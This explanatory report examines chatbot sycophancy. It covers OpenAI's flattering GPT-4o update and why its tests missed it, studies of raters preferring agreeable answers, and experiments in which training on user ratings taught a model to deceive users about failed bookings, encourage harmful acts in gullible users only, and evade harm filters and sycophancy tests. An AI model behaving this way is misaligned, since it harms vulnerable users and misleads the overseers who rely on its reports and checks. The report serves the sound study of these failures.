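Users' approval influenced the update a second time, after training, when OpenAI chose which version to release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company picked the handful of candidates that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then tested those on some of its users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI confirms that its A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,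 choices between two answers, and patterns of use.

A model that had learned to flatter would do well on all three measures. Training had pushed it towards answers that earned a thumbs-up, and thumbs-up ratings were also one of the measures used in the trial. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" to look better without being better. If the people in the trial share the quirks of the people whose ratings trained the model, flattery will appear as an improvement in the trial's results.

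The trial could have favoured flattery even if nobody had trained the model on ratings. Candidate models can differ slightly in how much they praise people as a side effect of other changes. If users like praise, the most flattering candidate has the best chance of winning. Even without the thumbs-based reward in training, user approval would therefore still have strongly influenced which candidate won.

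The figures on daily use also complicate OpenAI's first explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. HH did well both on whether users liked individual answers and on whether they returned the next day, which is a longer-term measure. OpenAI might have picked the same version even if it had looked further ahead, if it still measured whether people liked the model and came back. The trial may have been too short to tell, since users can enjoy compliments for a week but tire of them within a month.

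OpenAI had one check that relied on expert judgement. Its Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried out each candidate in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A team member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the candidate HH had seemed too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in extravagant language. OpenAI released HH anyway, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

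Users in the trial liked HH, yet people were complaining loudly within hours of the full release. Both reactions can be genuine. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 1% of them found the new tone disturbing, a trial with 10,000 users would have included about 100 such people, and the others' mild approval would have outweighed their objections in any average. After the full release, there would have been five million. Someone who was pleased when ChatGPT called them a genius could also see many others post the same compliment and realize that it meant nothing.

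The complaints don't prove that most users disliked the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it, and the majority who didn't complain may have enjoyed it or noticed nothing.

### Why the other tests missed it

Before the A/B test, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The company later admitted that these tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

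A model's high scores on mathematics tests are little evidence of whether it flatters users, because test questions usually don't come from someone with a stake in the answer. Flattery appears when a user has a plan, an opinion or a grievance and hopes the model will approve of it.

The safety tests had a different gap. They could block a release, but OpenAI says they focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user. Testers also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. The first kind of test covers someone who asks for help with a weapon, and the second covers someone in open distress. Neither covers a cheerful user who wants encouragement to quit a job and seems satisfied with the chatbot.

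OpenAI had reason to anticipate the problem. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company also had researchers studying related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made their work part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that a researcher identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021 and that Anthropic, a competitor, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

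### Did the flattery begin before April?

OpenAI's explanations focus on changes in the last week of April, but people had started complaining earlier. On 22 April, two days before the release began, Crouse reported in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (2025) that an update of 27 March had already made ChatGPT too sycophantic. In March, Altman and other company leaders also received a burst of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman blamed more than one update, writing that "the last couple of" them had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, 2025).

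According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to the late-March version, known internally as GG, which was itself sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead reports that OpenAI went back to a version from November 2024.

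OpenAI more likely restored the March version. It says it restored "the previous GPT‑4o version", which fits a month-old update better than a five-month-old one. The Decoder also reports that the restored version remained sycophantic. If so, the rollback removed the most extreme flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form.

An earlier start also weakens the case that the thumbs-based reward caused the flattery. If GG already flattered its users, a reward that OpenAI introduced a month later cannot have been the original cause. It could have made the flattery worse, which is close to OpenAI's claim that user feedback amplified the shift.

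The flattery may also have come from users' choices between answers. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers, asked which they preferred, and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. Such comparisons can reward flattery whenever one answer is more flattering than the other, so OpenAI could have trained the model to flatter without using the thumbs buttons. The Decoder doesn't say which updates used the comparisons or how much weight they had.

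Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause than OpenAI has been in public. They write that teams at the company examined HH's ingredients and "discovered the culprit", which was too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's statements describe the same kind of error, but they hedge with "may have" and include other possible causes. The reporters don't describe the analysis behind the finding, and "exchanges that users liked" could refer to thumbs-up ratings, the paired comparisons, or both. Since the finding comes from inside OpenAI, it isn't independent confirmation.

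### An oversight or a choice?

Accounts differ most on what OpenAI knew before the release. OpenAI says it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that the testers who tried the update did not explicitly flag it. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

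These accounts are consistent if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the experts were worried about something more specific than OpenAI's phrase "slightly off" suggests, and they had correctly named it. The reporting does not establish how much of this discussion reached the people who approved the release.

Some plaintiffs allege that the flattery was intentional. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over a user's suicide, claims that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic in order to keep people "hooked and engaged". In a second lawsuit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company built the model to maximise engagement, and quotes OpenAI's admission that the model's answers were overly supportive.

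A complaint gives one side's case, and the published evidence supports a narrower claim. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 OpenAI had come to treat the share of people who returned daily or weekly as an important measure, and HH did well on it. Managers can choose a flattering version because its figures look good, without intending to build a flatterer. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the reporters that the company pays attention to whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But people might also return for the compliments, and a count of returning users doesn't distinguish between the two reasons.

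The admission quoted in the Lines complaint also covers only one update, which OpenAI withdrew within a week, whereas the lawsuits concern GPT-4o more generally. OpenAI kept the model in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, apart from a brief removal in August 2025. A court would therefore learn more from evidence about the March version and its successors than from another apology for HH.

New York's attorney general has demanded documents from OpenAI on subjects including sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. In October 2026 eight other states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage users to trust it. As Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes, no court has established these allegations. The investigation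 and the lawsuits could still force OpenAI to disclose the reward weights and trial results that it left out of its explanations.

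## Why do sincere users approve of flattering answers?

The people who preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's trial were presumably sincere. Eighteen months earlier, researchers had found a similar tendency among crowdworkers who were paid to compare answers and had no reason to sabotage a chatbot.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. They used GPT-4 to describe how the paired answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then calculated how well each feature predicted the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and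 no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. They used the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, to score corrections against persuasive answers that agreed with the user. When the correction said only that the belief was false, the persuasive falsehood scored higher 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the belief was false, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still did so 45% of the time.

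Five crowdworkers also compared each falsehood with a correction that included an explanation. They usually preferred the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The falsehoods were unusually hard to beat because the researchers had picked each one as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes without correcting them. But when the researchers used the reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes and agreed less often with users' wrong suggestions. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so approval cannot have been its only source.

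In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a newer analysis from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ask whether the agreement that raters liked was a fault. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or doubt. They had an AI grader score how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human choices, the first of which Sharma and colleagues had also used.

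| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public on an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Ties were the most common result everywhere, and raters often favoured agreement when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer flattery.

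### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

Most of these raters were judging someone else's conversation or a made-up request. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans on a question people care about more, whether they were to blame in a quarrel.

In one experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their past to a version of GPT-4o and discussed it over eight rounds. Half the versions took the user's side and half the other side. People whose chatbot agreed with them rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for such questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship.

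The other two experiments asked 1,605 people to imagine themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. A single flattering reply raised their belief that they were right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and lowered their willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma, half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one.

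These differences show that people prefer a chatbot that supports them to one that condemns them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instructed the critical chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Few people would enjoy talking to it, whatever they think of flattery. The published paper acknowledges that the experiments had no neutral chatbot, and explains that participants often took neutral replies as agreement.

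Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot. To make it, they had a second program remove any language that validated the user from GPT-4o's ordinary answers. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly about a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third or so expected by chance.

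People therefore still prefer the flattering chatbot when it is compared with a neutral one, but the evidence of harm is weaker. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no less likely to consider that person's perspective, than people who talked to the neutral one. They did not measure quite the same things as Cheng and colleagues, but some of the gap in apologies may have come from the critical chatbot persuading people to apologise, rather than from the flattering one discouraging them.

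### Four causes, and what a better rating form could fix

A sincere user can approve of a flattering answer because she cannot see its error, shares the belief it affirms, wants comfort, or has not yet felt the harm it causes, and each of these causes calls for a different remedy.

The crowdworkers who judged the misconceptions are the clearest example of people who could not see the error. They were not the imagined user who held the false belief, and the researchers had kept them from looking anything up. A box marked "accurate" would not help raters in that position, because they would tick it for any answer that sounded right. It would help to give raters sources and time to check, and to ask again later about answers that get tested in use, such as code.

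Raters who share a mistaken belief are harder to help because they may see no need to check it. In Chatbot Arena, people judge answers to their own prompts. When those prompts made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers only played the part of users, the gap was 3.4 points. The two datasets differ in other ways too, but a larger gap in Chatbot Arena is what we would expect if people are more lenient towards answers that support their own views.

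Asking users whether a flattering answer was fair would achieve little. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described a chatbot that sided with them in a quarrel as "objective" or "honest". According to their preprint, these participants used such words about as often as people who had talked to a critical chatbot. Somebody without a stake in the quarrel has to judge whether the answer was fair.

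A better feedback form could help most with ratings that reflect a wish for comfort. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 391 people to rate several kinds of support after a conversation about a personal problem. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely ratings vary) higher than the neutral one for emotional support, and 0.73 higher for making people feel validated. The two did not differ clearly on practical advice or new perspectives. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot over the other two tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

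People can evidently tell comfort from useful advice when asked about each separately. A single thumbs-up button doesn't record that difference, but separate buttons for "I felt understood" and "this helped me decide" would. The developer would still have to choose how much each answer should count in training.

Asking users again a month later could reveal some delayed harm, such as regret over a resignation, but only if they connect the harm with the chatbot. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of the three chatbots or used none. Users of the sycophantic chatbot kept rating their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and felt increasingly understood. They also reported being less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70). Questions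 about the chatbot alone would not have detected this small difference.

Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers on the quarrel experiments, said in a news release quoted in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) that users know chatbots flatter them, but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred. Some of the harm also falls on people who never see the conversation, such as a sister who doesn't get an apology, and they can't rate the chatbot's answer.

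### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users demanded GPT-4o back. They described the old model under the hashtag #keep4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as "cold" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, but users protested again when it withdrew the model for good in February 2026.

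Sincere users are not trying to corrupt a model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who called GPT-4o "a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning after losing it. If this user had been pressing thumbs-up all year, the ratings would have been honest, and a filter for hostile users should not have removed them.

The posts are weaker evidence that people loved the flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of them and found signs of a personal bond in about 27%. About 13% concerned practical dependence, including one complaint that the sudden removal had hurt the user's business, and some posts fell into both groups. Nearly 59% fitted none of the study's categories. People can also become attached to a chatbot's humour or familiarity.

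The protesters also don't represent all users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of posts, about 57,400 judging by its percentages. Even if each post came from a different person, that would be about one in 9,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. People who were glad to see GPT-4o go, or didn't notice, had little reason to post under a hashtag for saving it. About 11% of the posts dealt with organising the campaign, so the collection also reflects the efforts of the campaign's most committed members.

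### Is it a mistake to want a warm chatbot?

Some of what looks like a taste for flattery may be a reasonable preference. When a man who has just lost his job asks whether he is a failure, reassurance may well be the right answer, since he doesn't need a balanced assessment. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines users' discussions of ChatGPT and found that some valued its validation and used it for emotional support. In many #keep4o posts, users treated the choice of model as a matter of principle, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

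People also have conflicting preferences. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Participants in another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues said they wanted emotional support much more from people close to them than from a chatbot. A rating after a conversation records what someone liked at that moment. It would be odd to treat that as their real preference and their considered answer as a mistake.

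Cheng and colleagues varied both the chatbot's tone and how favourable its verdict was. The verdict had a large effect on how right people thought they were, while a friendly, human-like style had no clear effect. A developer could therefore keep the friendly tone and still have the chatbot tell a user that she was unfair to her sister. Tone and verdict aren't fully separate, though. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their chatbots the same instructions about tone, and people still felt better understood by the one that agreed with them, so part of what users experience as warmth is agreement.

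Good evidence also suggests that people dislike flattery when they notice it. Many users complained about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and some of the discussions in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* make the point that praise from a chatbot that approves of everything is worthless. In an experiment with about 290 people, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that participants could easily tell a very sycophantic chatbot from a less sycophantic one. The correlations between sycophancy and trust ranged from −0.34 to 0.25 depending on the measure, so sycophancy does not always win people over.

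Naveed and Fain tested how far approval rises with flattery. They instructed three versions of GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and left a fourth unchanged. About 200 people discussed political topics with one of the four, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was by far the most accurate, at 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the unchanged version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Yet people found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the unchanged one.

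Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest advantage for flattery. But the pattern fits the other experiments. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time in a standard test, and Ibrahim and colleagues had to remove validating language from GPT-4o's answers to make them neutral. Approval seems to rise as a chatbot moves from criticism to ordinary agreeableness, and then to level off. If so, training on ratings would make a model less likely to correct people even if its users didn't want extravagant praise.

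### How much of the "sincere majority" is established?

The idea that a sincere majority teaches chatbots to flatter combines two claims, that most people who rate answers are sincere and that most sincere people prefer flattery.

The experiments assume that most users are sincere. Their participants were paid volunteers with no reason to mislead a chatbot, so the results show how sincere people respond but not how common they are among ChatGPT's users. The closest thing to a count is Meta's finding that about 70% of BlenderBot 3 participants were not adversarial, but it covers only visitors to one much-publicised demo. It is reasonable to assume that most people use an assistant for their own purposes, but nobody has shown that this was true of the people whose ratings trained GPT-4o.

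The second claim has direct support only in personal matters, and only from a slim majority. Of 500 participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, with a margin of error of about four points either way. All were Americans asking for advice on their own lives. On questions of fact, the crowdworkers who compared replies to misconceptions usually preferred the truthful ones.

Training can produce flattery even if most users don't want it. When two answers differed in agreeableness, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that learned this preference would score the more agreeable answer about 0.36 higher. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier business plan example, and no opposing reward, reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of producing that answer rather than the less agreeable one by more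 than 30.

This calculation exaggerates the effect, since real training has other rewards and agreeable answers may win partly because they are better in other ways. But it does show why the many ties in the table are not reassuring. A reward model learns from the pairs where raters expressed a preference, so a minority who like being agreed with can skew those pairs if everyone else is indifferent.

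## Can training on approval teach a model to manipulate users?

A minority of users can shape a model's answers even when everyone else objects, provided the model can tell which users are in that minority. Williams and colleagues showed this with simulated users in a 2024 paper (revised in 2025). They call a user "gameable" if a chatbot can win good ratings from them by harmful means, such as approving of a relapse into drug use. They tested how ratings from such users would affect a model that had previously behaved well.

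### A training loop with simulated users

The main experiments start with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta with 8 billion weights that had already gone through safety training. Each round has four steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written about 128,000 openings for these conversations, and no run used the same one twice.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates the answers from 1 to 10. In most settings this was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
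3. A program labels the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignores the rest. Out of 160 conversations, that leaves ten of each.
4. The program trains the model on these examples with KTO, the method for single ratings, and the new version starts the next round.

The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers then examined the version with the highest ratings, since a developer would probably release that one. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grade most of the behaviour.

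Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because the method can only reinforce what the model already writes, and the original model wrote almost nothing harmful outside one of the four settings. Small differences between answers seem to have been enough. If a slightly more permissive answer gets a better rating, the next round starts from a slightly more permissive model.

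### What the model learned in each setting

| Setting | Openings | What led to good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800, on 12 problems such as gambling, drinking and theft | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage it |
| Failed bookings | 12,800, for flights, hotels, restaurants and events | No mention of an error | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or ask for more details |
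| Advice on risky acts | 25,600, on 8 acts such as smoking or skipping medication | A good experience after the act | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 12,800, from users with four ideologies | Agreement with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin again before a food critic's visit, and the trained model called it a great idea. A pharmacist who was thinking of selling stolen medicine to pay for her gambling got advice on how to avoid being noticed.

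In the booking conversations, the software always returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot cheerfully told a couple planning an anniversary dinner that their table was reserved, although it wasn't.

The risky acts involved a longer chain of cause and effect. A transplant patient asked whether it was safe to miss a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the model suggested trusting their gut. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that the patient would skip the dose, and the program used that probability to pick the outcome at random. Patients who skipped the dose always had a pleasant experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation, so the model could get higher ratings by making patients more likely to skip it.

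The original model already tended to agree with users about politics. After training, it told one user that violence was necessary for change and cited Stalin as an example.

Some of these habits carried over to other tasks. A model trained only on risky acts also lied consistently about bookings.

### Two users in a hundred

These first experiments assumed that every user rewards harmful answers. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic for therapy conversations, because many people with a drinking problem would rate a hard truth above an excuse. They therefore divided the therapy users into those who were susceptible to manipulation and those who were not. Each conversation began with a note, like those in a chatbot's memory, listing the user's age, job, problem and character traits. The traits implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot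 and that the others were independent. The groups also rated answers differently. In conversations about overspending, for example, susceptible users wanted approval, while the others wanted the chatbot to tell them to stop.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In the researchers' example, a man called Mateo shouts at his kitchen staff and his wife and wants help with his anger. His message was the same in both versions, but the note describing him changed. When the note described him as independent, the model praised his honesty and offered to look for the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the model blamed his staff and family for being weak and told him to assert his dominance.

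The size of the susceptible group made almost no difference to how much harmful behaviour its members received, according to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers' summary for the forum LessWrong. The formula for the best possible model in reinforcement learning helps explain why. It gives the best mixture of answers for each conversation separately, regardless of the share of users who have that conversation. The memory note is part of the conversation, so the best answers for the susceptible 2% don't depend on the other 98%. KTO uses a different loss, but it also evaluates each answer in the context of its own conversation.

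A group's size still matters in practice because training needs examples. The researchers argue that the number of examples probably matters more than their share of the data, just as a language model can talk about Paris without 5% of its training text being about the city.

An average rating can hide the problem. Suppose susceptible users rate harmful approval 9 and good advice 4, while everyone else rates harmful approval 2 and good advice 8.

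| What the model does | Rating from the 2% | Rating from the 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Gives everyone harmful approval | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Gives harmful approval only to the 2% | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting earns the highest average satisfaction, so training favours it. A developer who watched only the average would see it rise by a tenth of a point. A check for harm would also raise little concern, because a random sample of 100 conversations would contain only about two bad ones. But 2% of users is ten million people on a service with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in spring 2025.

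### How easily can a model recognise susceptible users?

The notes made recognition easy, since they came close to labelling the susceptible users. The researchers therefore tried other cues, this time with half of the users susceptible:

- In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target the gullible one, perhaps because the word "gullible" had at first made it more careful.
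- Without notes, and with only subtle differences between the users' messages, the model struggled to tell the groups apart in conversations of one turn but managed it in conversations of two.
- With identical openings, it could rely only on how users replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

The colours show that a model can exploit vulnerability without understanding it. It can use any detail that correlates with people's ratings, and a real user's saved memories contain plenty of details.

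Because the openings were identical, targeting may not work as well for very small groups without such clear cues. Suppose a remark appears in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. If the groups are equally large, a person who makes the remark has a 79% chance of being susceptible. If only 2% of users are susceptible, the chance is 7%. With the invented ratings above, harmful approval raises the expected rating only when the chance exceeds about 55%. A weak cue could therefore be enough to target a large minority but not a tiny one.

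The revised paper qualifies the 2% result more carefully than the first version did. It specifies that the result comes from a setting where the memory notes can identify susceptible users, and adds that targeting will depend partly on how easy such users are to recognise.

Developers have good reasons to give models this kind of information. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for training on what each person wants, but concedes that a model with knowledge of someone's biases and emotional weaknesses could tailor its persuasion to them. Williams and colleagues compare the result of their training to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Backdoors are usually the work of attackers, and Hilel and colleagues found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a small amount of malicious feedback was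 enough to spread false information. In the therapy experiment, the trigger was a description of a person, and no attacker was involved.

### Is this manipulation?

Manipulation usually implies intent. To look for intent, the researchers asked a model trained with 10% susceptible users to write out its reasoning before each answer. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and only one of 20 answers advised against taking it. A few passages of the reasoning openly described exploiting the user's dependence.

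The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who construct reasons for what they already want to do. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. They also repeatedly instructed the model to explain its goals, which may have made its justifications more elaborate. These passages are therefore weak evidence of intent, but the training result doesn't depend on them. Whether or not the model had anything like a plan, its answers changed with the user's weaknesses and raised ratings at the user's expense.

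### Safety data and a filter

The researchers first tried adding public datasets of human judgements about safe and unsafe answers to every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they reduced harm only slightly in some settings and had little effect in therapy conversations.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried asking it a general question about harm, giving it a long list of principles, and having it use a five-point scale with a low threshold. Another version used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best and none solved the problem.

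In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed much of the plainly harmful material, yet the model still learned to produce it. The researchers suspect that the model extrapolated from milder examples. Suppose a user rates "only you can decide whether to drink tonight" above "please don't drink tonight". A filter may let both answers through, and training on that preference still pushes the model towards giving permission. If this explanation is right, a developer would also have to check which kinds of harmless-looking answers users rate higher.

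In the booking setting, the filter mostly failed to detect the harm. It stopped the model from inventing reservations, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival and worried that subtitles might be tiring. When the search for tickets failed, the model agreed that they might be and suggested trying a shorter film first. The user could not have known that the system was down.

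The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see errors and that hiding one was deceptive. GPT-4o-mini did detect this behaviour in the final evaluation, when the researchers used a separate prompt to check specifically whether the model was nudging users not to book. A more specific filter might therefore have worked better, but a developer would have to think of the trick before the model learned it.

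### What standard tests showed

The researchers also ran two sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues. One measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the model's quiz answers, and the other measures how much it changes the model's feedback on arguments, poems and math solutions. They also ran a public toxicity test, which scores the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

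| Model | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Failed bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

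The tests gave some warning about the models that flattered everybody, but the model that targeted 2% of users looked no worse than the original. The test prompts don't involve bookings, and they never set off the harmful behaviour because they contain no note about a gullible user.

The safety data made matters worse in one respect, because the model trained on it scored better than the original on all three tests but still encouraged therapy users in harmful plans. A developer who relied on these tests would have chosen it over the original.

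In the discussion under the LessWrong summary, the researchers guess that adding the character notes to the test prompts would expose much more of the problem. They also think a developer could feasibly run such tests regularly on all users' saved memories, though the tests would probably miss some of the harm.

### Would it happen in a real product?

The experiment shows how a model changes when users reward harmful responses, but not how many real users would reward them. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward the model for approving of behaviour such as overspending. Real people often like validation, but they may not give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encourages them to use heroin. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of users who reward harmful responses is enough to teach a model to manipulate, but this is true only if the model can recognise those users.

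They also acknowledge that some settings are unrealistic. Real booking systems don't fail every time, and risky acts don't always turn out well. The booking assistant's instructions came close to suggesting the deception, because they pointed out that users wouldn't know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it.

Ratings are also much scarcer in real products. The simulation scored every conversation, whereas Meta's users left a heart on about one message in a thousand. At that rate, ten million messages would yield about 10,000 hearts, and only about 200 would come from a susceptible 2% of users if they rated as often as everyone else. A large service could collect many more, though they would be spread over many topics.

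Another important difference is that approval was the only reward in training, whereas commercial developers combine it with others, including rewards for safety. In the invented example, susceptible users rate harmful approval five points above good advice, so a safety penalty of more than five points would remove the incentive to target them. The penalty would probably work for praise of heroin, which any safety check should recognise. But it might fail for a gentle suggestion to put off buying tickets, which even a specially instructed filter often let through.

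The researchers found similar behaviour in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Even the largest has less than a sixth as many weights as BlenderBot 3. A larger model might infer users' traits more accurately, but its safety training might also be harder to undo. The researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. But when they tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, the process became unstable and didn't significantly increase harm.

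The division into two fixed kinds of user is a simplification too. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance varied with how a model framed its message, such as by appealing to authority or urgency, and concluded that vulnerability is "not necessarily a fixed user characteristic". If so, a saved description of someone's personality would be a less reliable cue to whether they are vulnerable. But more than 2% of users might be susceptible at some time, such as the week after a divorce.

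Related experiments make the general mechanism more plausible. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so the rise in disinformation could still be small in absolute terms if disinformation was rare to begin with. The audiences were also simulated, and the study examined how models persuade whole audiences, not whether they single out vulnerable individuals.

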